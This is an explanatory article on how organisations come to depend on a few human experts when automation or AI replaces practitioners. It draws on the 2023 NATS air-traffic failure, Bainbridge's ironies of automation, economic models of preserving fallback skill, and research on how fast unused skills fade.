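# Dependence on a few human experts when AI replaces practitioners

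## How a skill comes to rest on a few people

When a machine takes over skilled work, an organisation usually keeps some people who can still do that work, either to check the machine or to stand in when it fails. The organisation depends on a few experts when so few of these people remain that losing one or two would leave nobody to do either job. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about this problem since at least the early 1980s, when their examples were chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question because it takes over work that includes diagnosis, writing and judgement, but much of the evidence still comes from the older machines.

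### A failure in British air traffic control

A 2023 failure in UK air traffic control, which involved no AI, shows what dependence on a few experts looks like when something goes wrong. On the morning of 28 August, a public holiday, a computer system at NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The system had to find the part of the route inside UK airspace and pass it to the controllers. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave the UK and chose Deauville in France, code DVL. But the DVL in the airline's original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. As a result, the aircraft appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The software treated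 the data as corrupt and disconnected to prevent false information from reaching a controller. The backup took over, read the same plan and disconnected too, all within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies and stood in separate rooms, but they ran the same software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

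Staff then had to type in the flight plans themselves. Working at seven terminals, they could process about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 an hour the system handles on a busy day. They kept the traffic safe, but only because NATS and Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, held aircraft on the ground.

The engineer on site, who gives the first response for 50 to 60 different systems, could not restart the flight-plan system. A more specialised engineer, on call at home, tried to fix it remotely, then travelled in and arrived three and a quarter hours after the failure. A few minutes later NATS contacted the design expert, who did not recognise the fault message. After more than four hours NATS reached the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers knew better than anyone at NATS how the system worked with the message switch feeding it. Frequentis Comsoft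 estimated that it found the cause within half an hour of the call. The switch was holding the bad plan at the front of its queue and resending it after every restart. Once NATS's engineers knew this, they fixed the fault quickly. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

According to an addendum of July 2024, the 2018 version of the software had a check that would have sent the strange plan to a human and kept processing the others. NATS did not know the check existed, so it could not notice when a 2021 rewrite left it out. Safeguards still fail to catch routine changes of this kind. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two outages in November 2026, neither with a known link to AI. One affected Microsoft's office services, and the other stopped every departing flight in the United States for over four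 hours.

Nothing in the review suggests that the NATS engineers had lost a skill. The manufacturer knew the interface best, so the case is evidence about what happens once only a few people have the knowledge, not about how automation might cause practitioners to lose it.

### Counting experts, and what the count leaves out

The failure that morning involved two human abilities. Fallback skill is the ability to do the work unaided when the automated system fails, is out of service or meets a case it cannot handle. It is needed for recovery, which means restoring the service after it has failed. Verification capacity is the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. It is needed for oversight, which means noticing that a system is wrong and correcting it. At NATS an alarm signalled the failure at once, but recovery took most of the working day.

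A single point of failure is a part of a system, here a person or small group, whose loss stops the whole system from working because nothing can replace it in time. Programmers measure this with the bus factor, the smallest number of people whose sudden departure would leave a project unable to continue. The name comes from asking what would happen if a bus hit them. Researchers have computed the bus factor for public software projects and often found it to be low. Businesses have an older notion, key-person risk, which mostly concerns executives whose loss an insurer can price. The bus factor is the number of people who have the scarcest necessary skill. If thirty people can type in flight plans but only two can clear the queue, the bus factor is two.

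The bus factor is a head count, which is only one of four quantities that people tend to confuse when they talk about "losing expertise".

The number of people who have a skill matters because each of them is sometimes unavailable. Suppose each expert is unavailable on 30 percent of days, independently of the others. If there is only one expert, nobody is available on 30 percent of days. If there are three, that falls to 2.7 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). The lower figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, since a public holiday can make all three unavailable at once.

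A group's average skill does not show how evenly that skill is spread. Suppose ten operators would each score 60 out of 100 on a test of manual control, while in another group of ten, one would score 96 and the rest 56. Both groups average 60. If an emergency requires a score of 80, nobody in the first group could handle it and one person in the second could. If it requires 58, all ten people in the first group could handle it, but still only one in the second. The average therefore cannot show whether an organisation depends on a few experts, and the spread can show this only when combined with an estimate of how hard the emergency will be.

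The time it takes to train a replacement also matters. If six experts each have a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any year, and a newcomer needs five years to reach their level, an average of between two and three of the six will leave before the first replacement is ready. With one year of training, the average is 0.6. Money does not always shorten the wait. NATS told the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel that keeping a system specialist on site at all hours would take 102 more engineers and £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. It also doubted that the new engineers could build and keep the expertise, because the existing specialists acquire theirs by working on system projects and the extra staff would mostly be waiting for faults. Part of what they would lack is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never fully write down.

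### The chain from automation to dependence

The worry is that AI will produce this condition where it did not exist before. The argument has six steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The machine does the routine work. Sales of the software do not establish this. One needs records of how many cases people still handle unaided, before and after.
2. Practitioners practise less, and their unaided performance falls. The decline of a trained skill during a period without practice is called skill decay. Showing it takes a test without the machine, on the same people before and after, beside a comparison group that went on practising.
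3. Fewer newcomers enter. Hiring and training records can show a fall, but an economic downturn produces one too, so the comparison has to separate occupations that AI affects from similar ones that it does not.
4. Experts retire or leave. Ages and departure rates are easy to find. Whether the leavers passed on their tacit knowledge is harder to learn, and matters more.
5. The remaining skill sits with a few people. This takes a count of those who can do the task to the necessary standard, and the count has to rest on a test, because job titles outlive abilities.
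6. A failure calls on that skill. Incident records can show who restored the service and how long it took. The difficult part is to estimate how much faster a larger group would have done it.

Evidence that one step occurs is weak evidence that the whole sequence will. If each of the five transitions had an 80 percent chance of following from the step before, all five would happen about one time in three. Employers can also deliberately interrupt the sequence by paying for practice they do not immediately need.

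The first two steps have the clearest mechanism. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on precision medicine, describes an account in which clinicians who delegate a task lose the repetition, correction and consolidation that had kept their ability robust. A better machine leaves fewer occasions to practise, which is why *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of firms' investment in skill, treats reliability as a cause of the loss of skill. The process is also slow. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) place it in the last of four stages of working with AI, after an organisation has used the system for some time, so an afternoon's experiment could easily miss it.

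The evidence that this happens with AI is limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one contested field study of doctors, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It also cites a large body of results on earlier technologies that suggest the opposite, and acknowledges that a person and an AI together are often more capable than the person was before. That last point is compatible with the chain, which concerns what the person can do once the AI is gone.

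### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), which discusses process plants, with some examples from cockpits. It starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and wants to do without one. But designers make mistakes too, and their errors can be a major source of operating problems. The designer also leaves the operator every task that was too hard to automate. The operator's job becomes an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

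Taking over manual control from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. The veteran may set the plant oscillating and then be unable to tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from the corrections. Operators also tend to be called on to take over when something is already wrong and the task demands more skill than usual.

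Taking over also requires diagnosis. People most easily recall the knowledge they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Without practice, they understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge argues that the new systems are "riding on their skills", and that nobody can expect the same skills of successors who have only ever watched. If that is right, a safety record from the first years of automation is a poor guide to later years, even if the machine never changes.

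Having the operator watch and call someone more senior is not enough, because the senior person's skill also fades without practice. Experiments on vigilance have also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

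Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator must check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Where the rules are explicit, the computer applies them faster than anyone can follow. Where the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no better judgement with which to overrule it. The operator can only ask whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, and Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

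Bainbridge suggested remedies but had doubts about them. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. (Some licensed trades have a recency requirement, which means a person must have performed the task a set number of times within a recent period.) No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general strategies. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, it should be automatic. Where a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Ironically, the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

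The paper reports no experiment of its own and presents the point about successors only as "some concern", so it is best read as a set of mechanisms that others could test. Its pessimism also depends on people having to act quickly. Bainbridge allowed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a lawyer checking an AI-drafted contract usually has a few hours to do it.

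### Three ways a supervisor can fail

A human supervisor can let an error through for two reasons besides the obvious one, lost skill. Both can affect even an expert in full practice.

One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which the supervisor knows how to do the work but has not been following the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over in seconds doesn't have time to do this. Human-factors researchers attribute this loss of awareness largely to a shift from active to passive processing, because a person who only watches takes in less than one who must act. In an experiment where an expert system automated a navigation task and then failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. According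 to slides hosted by NASA, more automation brings larger benefits while it works and larger problems when it fails, and displays that show the machine's workings may reduce those problems.

The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss problems it does not flag. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, a lapse in monitoring that appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for people's attention. They traced both to how people allocate attention, and found both in experts as well as beginners.

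Tests can distinguish lost skill, being out of the loop, and automation bias. In the first test, the supervisor handles a case from the start, with full information and no machine. Failure there points to lost skill. Someone who passes that test but fails when the machine hands over halfway through was out of the loop, and someone who passes it but fails after seeing wrong advice shows automation bias. The remedy depends on which problem it is, because more practice restores a lost skill, but a well-practised supervisor may still not know what the plant has been doing for the past hour. The distinction also matters when reading accident reports, where all three look like mistakes the person should have known to avoid.

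### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

A further distinction is between people who have lost a skill and people who never had it. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) presents together three terms that writers on medical education use.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person or workforce once had, after a machine takes over the work. Bainbridge's veteran who makes the plant oscillate is one example. In medicine, the usual example is a disputed finding that experienced doctors detected fewer growths in colonoscopies without AI after AI had come into routine use. The word can also mean a reduction in the skill that a task requires, which is the sense *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives first. Evidence that a job has become easier therefore doesn't show that the people doing it have become less able.

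Never-skilling happens when newcomers fail to learn a skill because a machine does the work through which people used to learn it. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) relay the example of a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, who had a flawless AI-written note on a patient but struggled to explain the reasoning in it. One anecdote cannot show that AI was the cause, because residents struggled to explain their reasoning before they had AI. It does show that the problem is hard to see from outside when the written work is good. The before-and-after tests that detect deskilling would miss never-skilling, because the trainees have no earlier, better performance to compare against. Detecting it requires comparing trainees who learned with the machine to trainees who learned without it.

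Mis-skilling means learning an AI's errors. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students saw misleading AI-generated explanations. Their diagnoses became less accurate than those of students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. A drop in accuracy while the bad advice is on the screen is strictly automation bias. It becomes mis-skilling if the students carry the error into later cases that they judge alone, which only a second test without the AI can establish. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes mis-skilling as a risk at any stage of a career, wherever a clinician absorbs wrong output without checking it.

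Mis-skilling may be the most awkward of the three for an organisation that wants a fallback. Deskilled veterans often know that their skill is rusty, and novices are easy to recognise. But people who have learned the machine's errors are confident and hold the right certificates, so a head count of skilled staff includes them. They are also likely to be wrong on the same cases as the machine, which makes them a poor check on it for the same reason that the second computer at NATS was a poor backup for the first.

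## Models of how much human skill an organisation keeps

The simplest model is the head count. If n experts are each available with probability p and their absences are independent, all of them are missing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.8 this is 4 percent with two experts and 0.03 percent with five.

Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of an event that removes every expert at once, such as an epidemic. The probability of having no experts becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 8.8 percent with two experts and 5.0 percent with five. Adding more experts beyond five would change almost nothing, because the shared cause now accounts for nearly all of the risk. With five experts, halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce the risk more than any amount of hiring.

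Automation can itself be a shared cause. If everyone in a department uses the same tool, they all stop practising at about the same time, and a rota of five may list five people who can no longer do the job. The formula cannot show this because it takes each person's ability as given. How much ability people keep depends partly on how much the organisation will pay for practice, and economists have built several models of that decision. They assumed most of their parameter values rather than measuring them in a workplace, so the numbers that follow illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

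### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help them look for a particular kind of error. The checker is sometimes unavailable, and the staff then have to review without it. In each period the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for.

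The model takes its account of detection from signal detection theory, which describes how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. Each piece of work gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty work looks more suspicious on average, but some sound work looks bad and some faulty work looks fine, so the reviewer needs a threshold. A reviewer who accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average for sound work. The share of faulty work that lands above the threshold is then

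Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. K is the human capability that practice and training have built, G is the checker's contribution, and 0.25 stands for what people without the specific training can see. The square root is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound one, in standard deviations. With K and G both at zero, people catch about 13 percent of errors.

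Take an organisation with a mediocre checker, for which G is 2.25. After a long spell in which the checker works, it settles at K = 5.12. The sum under the root is 7.62, the root is 2.76, and detection is 86.8 percent. When the checker fails, G drops to zero, the sum falls to 5.37 and detection to 75.0 percent. (With K rounded to two decimals the formula gives 74.9.)

An organisation with an excellent checker (G = 16) settles at K = 0.48. While the checker works, the sum is 16.73, its square root is 4.09 and detection is 99.3 percent. When the checker first fails, the sum falls to 0.73 and detection falls to 21.5 percent, not much better than people with no specific training would manage.

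| Checker | G | Routine practice kept | K | Detection with checker | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation in this model lets skill fade because of diminishing returns, even though it bears the full harm of every error it misses and foresees how fast skill will fade. Starting from K = 0.48, one more unit of human capability raises detection from 53 to 64 percent beside the mediocre checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent beside the excellent one. The unit would be worth far more during an outage, when it would raise detection from 21 to 37 percent, but the chance that an outage follows a period in which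 the checker works is only 3 percent. So the organisation cuts back, giving up practice before training because the first units of skill cost less to build in a course than by taking routine work back from the machine.

The organisation has done well by its own measure. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the mediocre checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other organisation.

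How well this result applies to a real workplace depends on a few assumptions, some of which are easy to break. The most important is that people add information while the checker is working. If they mattered only when it was down, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The formula also adds K to G, which is right only if people and the checker make errors independently. If staff learned the job from the checker's output, their K would add less than the formula implies. Finally, the model assumes that skill fades without practice and is costly to replace. If cheap training makes up for the lost practice, the reserve need not shrink.

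A more technical exception arises when an organisation tolerates false alarms on less than about 2.3 percent of sound work. Skill and the checker then reinforce each other over a range in which people catch fewer than half of the errors. Most faulty work in that range falls below the threshold for raising an alarm, and more evidence from either skill or the checker moves it towards the threshold, where further evidence helps most. A better checker could therefore make practice more worthwhile. The original result still holds if the checker, together with people who have no specific training, already catches at least half of the errors.

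The value of human skill to an organisation depends on how long each outage lasts, as well as on total downtime. Gan and Gan compare checkers that are each down 20 percent of the time. If outages occur at random each period, the first unit of human capability is worth 2.46 to the organisation whether or not the checker is currently working. If outages are rarer but longer, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. Long outages therefore give the organisation less reason to train people in advance and more reason to start after the checker fails, which is a problem if training takes years.

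### How large the reserve has to be

The simulation is optimistic on this point because it assumes that new training takes effect in the next period. Gan and Gan have a separate rule for slower training. Suppose the organisation needs a capability of 1 to meet its standard, loses 10 percent of its capability each period, and gets no help from new training until four periods after the checker fails. It must make four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has, one when the checker fails and one in each of the next three periods. If it starts with exactly 1, its capability falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it is below standard from the second round on. To still have 1 in the fourth round, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

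In general, the starting stock is the required capability divided by the survival rate raised to the power of the delay minus one. Departures also lower the survival rate. If they took away another 10 percent of what remained each period, the survival rate would be 0.81 and the organisation would need to start at 1.88. People already in training reduce the starting stock needed. If they added 0.1 in each period, a starting stock of 1 would be enough, because they would replace each loss as it occurred.

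The rule sets the requirement too high if working by hand during the outage maintains people's skills, or if outside help arrives sooner. It also matters little in a failure like the one at NATS, which ended before anyone's skills could have faded. It applies better when a supplier withdraws a product, or when the work changes so much that the checker no longer covers it.

An organisation that minimises its expected cost will not necessarily choose the required capability of 1. Expected cost weighs each outage by its probability, so a rare outage counts for little however badly it would go, whereas a guaranteed minimum applies whenever an outage happens. In the simulation, requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of the errors unaided adds no cost with the mediocre or the intermediate checker, because those organisations already hold enough skill. With the excellent checker,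 it adds 0.106 per period to a cost of 0.701, or about 15 percent. The total of 0.807 is still well below the 1.203 with the intermediate checker. On these numbers, an organisation could use the best checker and keep a usable reserve of skill at a lower cost than with the intermediate checker, but it has no reason to keep that reserve unless someone sets the minimum.

A minimum also means the organisation does not have to estimate how often rare outages happen, which it can seldom learn from its own history. Making the organisation liable for its errors helps, but does not achieve the same thing. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage, and one that bears all of it catches 50 percent. But the organisation with the excellent checker catches only 21.5 percent, even though it bears all of the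 harm.

Besides keeping human skill, an organisation can protect itself during an outage by having staff accept more false alarms and send more work for a second look. In the worst-placed organisation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra skill. The human reserve can be small or zero if the work can safely wait, or if a second checker is independent enough of the first.

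### Which workers stay in practice

Gan and Gan use a single number for the capability of the whole organisation, so their model cannot show whether ten people or one person holds it. *Managing the Human Fallback*, by Singh, Ghosh and Dai, follows workers of different skill and focuses on those who are worse at the task than the AI is when it functions. The firm chooses each worker's "engagement", which is how much of the work it routes through them. Engagement lowers output today, because the AI would have done the work better, but it maintains a skill that the firm will need when the AI fails.

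The model distinguishes improvements in an AI's capability (how good its output is when it functions) from improvements in its reliability (how often it functions). A worker can lose considerable practice when the AI becomes more reliable. With the learning and forgetting rates in one of the paper's examples, a worker must take part in 57 percent of the work to maintain their skill if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and in 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time.

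A firm whose workers cannot leave sets a target, the level of skill at which someone can take over adequately, and pays to bring people up to it. It gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn, so an hour of practice adds more skill, and because the pay rise that comes with the added skill is smaller at the bottom of the scale. It gives no practice to workers who will stay above the target anyway, and lets their skill decline. Many workers therefore end up near the same adequate level, which protects the firm well against ordinary failures but poorly against a failure that requires someone exceptional.

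In Singh, Ghosh and Dai's model, greater future AI reliability makes a firm engage its workers less. Greater future AI capability has no effect, because the worker's later skill matters only when the AI is down. In Gan and Gan's model, however, better machine output alone is enough to shrink the reserve of human skill. The models disagree because they assume the human does different things while the machine is working. Gan and Gan's model better describes a lawyer who reads every AI-drafted contract, because the lawyer adds information to each one. A specialist contacted only when a driverless car meets an ambiguous road is closer to Singh, Ghosh and Dai's fallback worker.

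The model has a serious gap in its treatment of experts. It assumes that workers at or above the AI's level always keep their skill, so it cannot represent the experienced operator Bainbridge describes, who loses skill while monitoring an automated system.

### Who pays when workers can leave

A firm that pays for practice may lose the worker to a competitor. Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), the classic treatment of this problem, distinguishes general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which raises a worker's output mainly at the firm that provides it.

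In a competitive labour market, general training raises the wage that other firms would offer by as much as it raises the worker's output. The firm that did the training has to match that wage, so it recovers nothing and will provide the training only if somebody else pays. The trainee pays by accepting lower wages at first. Someone who could produce 100 a day and whose training costs 30 a day, including the output lost while learning, earns 70. Becker therefore rejected the common argument that the threat of poaching stops firms from training people, because poaching hurts only a firm that has paid for the training itself.

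His example of an employer that did pay for training was the American military, which trained pilots and mechanics and then paid them less than civilian employers would. It attracted recruits easily but had great difficulty keeping them once they were trained. At the time, well over 90 percent of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

Other employers will not pay more for specific training, so a worker has no reason to bear the whole cost, but a firm that bears all of it loses its money when the worker quits. Becker concluded that the worker and the firm would share the cost and the return. Much fallback skill, such as reading a scan without software, is general. Knowing how one company's message switch behaves after a restart is mostly specific, so in Becker's theory the employer has a reason to invest in that knowledge and to pay enough to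 keep the person who has it.

Trainees have traditionally paid for their training by doing useful routine work for low wages. If AI does that work for almost nothing, a trainee's immediate output may be worth 20 a day rather than 100. With the same training cost of 30, Becker's equation then gives a wage of minus 10, meaning the trainee would have to pay the firm. Paying to be trained is not absurd, since people pay for university, but it would be a large change for a trade that used to pay its juniors a salary.

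Real labour markets are less competitive than Becker's theory requires. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) argued in *Beyond Becker*, a survey of later theories, that firms do pay for general training when labour markets are imperfect, and they discussed supporting evidence. If a worker cannot easily get the full value of a new skill elsewhere, the current employer keeps part of the return. Becker's result is best treated as a limiting case that is most accurate where experts can change employers easily.

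*Managing the Human Fallback* gives another reason for firms to invest in skill even when workers can leave. If two identical firms pay the same wage for the same skill, workers choose partly by which job will teach them more, because more skill means higher pay later. Offering practice therefore helps a firm recruit, especially among workers just below the AI's level. Letting them do the work reduces output only slightly, and because wages rise increasingly steeply with skill, a small improvement raises their later pay more than it would for less skilled workers. Mobility can therefore reverse the firm's choice, so that it gives practice to the most skilled workers below the AI's level rather than the least skilled. The firm's unaided skill would then be concentrated in fewer workers.

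The reversal happens only if workers care a good deal about what a job will teach them. If they respond only weakly, Becker's logic applies and the firm invests less than it would if nobody could leave. The two firms may also choose differently. In one numerical example, one firm gives its workers full practice and the other gives none. The firm that gives none earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47) because it can hire people its rival has trained. The AI in that example fails 72 percent of the time in the first period and 48 percent in the second, so the example shows that free-riding can happen but is weak evidence of how common it would be.

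### The augmentation trap

In the models so far, the firm makes every decision. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) considers cases where the person who decides how much AI to use is not the person whose skill it reduces. In its model, a person's skill moves towards a level set by how much of the work they still do unaided, so someone who hands half of it to the AI ends up with half of their potential skill.

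In the model, workers who decide for themselves how much to use AI can still end up producing less than they did without it. Suppose a worker's unaided output is 1 a year and the AI helps novices and veterans equally. At one setting within the range the paper plots, the worker's best choice is to use the AI for an eighth of the work. Output jumps to 1.11, but then skill fades, and output drops below 1 after about seven years and eventually settles at 0.98. A worker who discounts the future at 10 percent a year knowingly accepts this because the years of higher output come first. Caosun and Aral call the outcome steady-state loss.

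The paper uses the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which the worker ends up worse off over a whole career than if AI had never arrived. Workers who decide for themselves how much to use AI cannot fall into the trap, since they could choose not to use it. The trap can arise only when someone else decides, such as a manager who will have moved on before the skill is gone. In one example, a manager with a three-year horizon sets AI use at 26 percent of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. As a result, the worker's skill settles at 75 percent of its potential instead of 86 percent. The trap can also arise when the worker values the skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as the ability to find another job.

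The result most relevant to dependence on a few experts is that an AI tool can permanently split a workforce by skill if it helps beginners a lot and veterans very little. Beginners use the tool heavily, learn less and come to need it more, while veterans hardly use it and keep improving. If this effect is strong enough, workers' eventual skill depends on whether they start above or below a threshold. In the example that Caosun and Aral plot, potential skill is 5 and the threshold is about 1.67. Everyone who starts above the threshold reaches 5, and everyone who starts below it falls to zero. The split is most likely in occupations where expertise takes a long time to build. A manager with a shorter horizon raises the threshold, so more people fall below it.

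This model describes never-skilling mathematically. The people above the threshold when the tool arrives are the last experts the organisation will produce by itself, because every newcomer starts below the threshold. The problem stays hidden for some years because these experts are as good as ever, but eventually they retire. Caosun and Aral expect the gap to appear first in the middle ranks, where the organisation can no longer fill posts from within. They suggest holding back the AI until juniors have crossed the threshold.

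*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole cohorts of staff. The manager sees the savings on wages, and the organisation bears the later cost of losing its capacity to adapt. In every version of the calculation without an apprenticeship scheme, the savings, discounted at the manager's rate, are more than ten times the measurable part of that cost. The accounts contain no warning of the loss, because a falling wage bill looks the same whether or not the organisation still has juniors on the way to becoming experts.

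The trap depends on the strong assumption, which Caosun and Aral acknowledge, that using AI always reduces the skill a person builds. This excludes tools that teach, as well as new skills, such as judging AI output, that may be worth having. The rate of loss also looks severe, since a surgeon who operates two days a week instead of four seems unlikely to end up half as able. With a smaller loss, the worker in the example above might never fall below 1, so the model's practical importance depends on how fast people forget, which varies by task.

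### Measurements that would test the models

Researchers can measure most of what these models assume. Gan and Gan propose testing people alone, the checker alone, and the two together on the same new cases. Each test gives a value for the sum under the square root. If the value for the two together equals the sum of the other two, the formula holds. If it is lower, people and the checker overlap, or people are deferring to the machine. If it is higher, skill and the checker may be complements, and the argument that a better checker weakens the reserve may fail.

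Repeating the same tests over time and comparing the results with records of practice would show how fast skill fades, and training records would show how long it takes to train a replacement. The main obstacle is sample size. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures that sum with a standard error of about 0.8, while the organisation with the intermediate checker would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice, so one annual test would miss the decline. Detecting it would take many more cases, longer gaps between tests, or results pooled across many people.

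The important quantities in *Managing the Human Fallback* are how often the AI is unavailable or hands a case back, how well each worker does on tasks reserved for work without AI, and who gets those tasks. If the predicted reversal occurs, hands-on work would shift towards the stronger staff in places where people change jobs easily.

Caosun and Aral suggest looking at who uses the tool most. If it is experienced staff, the tool probably rewards expertise, while heavy use by juniors is a warning sign of the permanent split. They also propose an experiment that gives some managers short-term bonuses and others targets several years out, then tests their workers without AI. Workers under the managers with short-term bonuses should use more AI and lose more skill, but only with tools that are already close to causing a long-run loss.

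The most direct test of the link between automation and lost skill is a staggered rollout, in which teams receive the tool in random order and take tests without it before and after. Gan and Gan would also give randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether it prevents the decline. A trial meant to study dependence on a few experts should report each person's scores, since a team average would hide differences between members.

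## Experiments on forgetting and on learning with AI

The models in the previous section depend on how fast people forget, which psychologists have been measuring for more than a century. In most of their experiments, people learn a task, stop doing it for a while and then take a test. These experiments bear on the second step in the chain, in which people practise less and their unaided performance falls, but few of them involve automation. In newer randomised trials, researchers give some people an AI assistant while they learn or practise something, then test everybody without it. Most participants are beginners, so these trials are mainly evidence about never-skilling.

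### How fast unused skills fade

US aviation rules still reflect an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported in 1971. They trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, in which the pilot relies on the cockpit displays instead of the view outside, and tested them after four months without flying, according to *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014).

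Instrument flying combines several skills that fade at different rates. The pilots' hand-eye control of the aircraft held up fairly well, but according to the Flight Safety Foundation, their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These skills included recalling the steps of a procedure, tracking which ones remained, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. Regulators used the research when they set recency requirements. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly without passengers in conditions that allow navigation by sight, but the requirement for instrument flying covers only the previous six months.

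Four months without flying is more drastic than the effect of automation on airline pilots, who still follow procedures on every flight. The 1971 result therefore shows which skills are fragile, but not how much skill a working pilot loses by using the autopilot.

The best-known meta-analysis of such experiments, by Arthur and colleagues in 1998, statistically combined 189 results from 53 articles and expressed each loss of skill in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation would move someone from the middle of a freshly trained group to about its 16th percentile. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reproduced their results and repeated the analysis for studies from the same years, counting only skills that involve physical movement.

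| Time without practice | Average loss, Arthur and colleagues (number of results) | Average loss of accuracy in physical skills, Tatel (number of results) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
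| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

(The first figure for Arthur and colleagues leaves out three results from gaps of less than a day, which showed no loss. The range usually quoted from their paper, from 0.01 within a day to 1.40 after more than a year, differs slightly from these figures.)

Losses were generally larger after longer gaps, but they did not rise smoothly, partly because different studies used different tasks. Very few of the results cover the long gaps that matter most for a fallback. In the 1998 analysis, about half the results came from gaps of a week or less, and 2 percent came from gaps of more than a year.

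The large difference in the first row probably arises because the 1998 analysis included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel left out. Tatel also searched different databases, so the choice of tasks may not be the only reason.

Arthur and colleagues also found larger average losses on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and larger losses where researchers had scored accuracy (1.02) than where they had scored speed (0.33). People who return to a task after a long break may therefore look competent to a manager if they work at nearly their old pace, even though they make more mistakes.

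A later and much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports, again only for skills with a physical component. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. Without use, people lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

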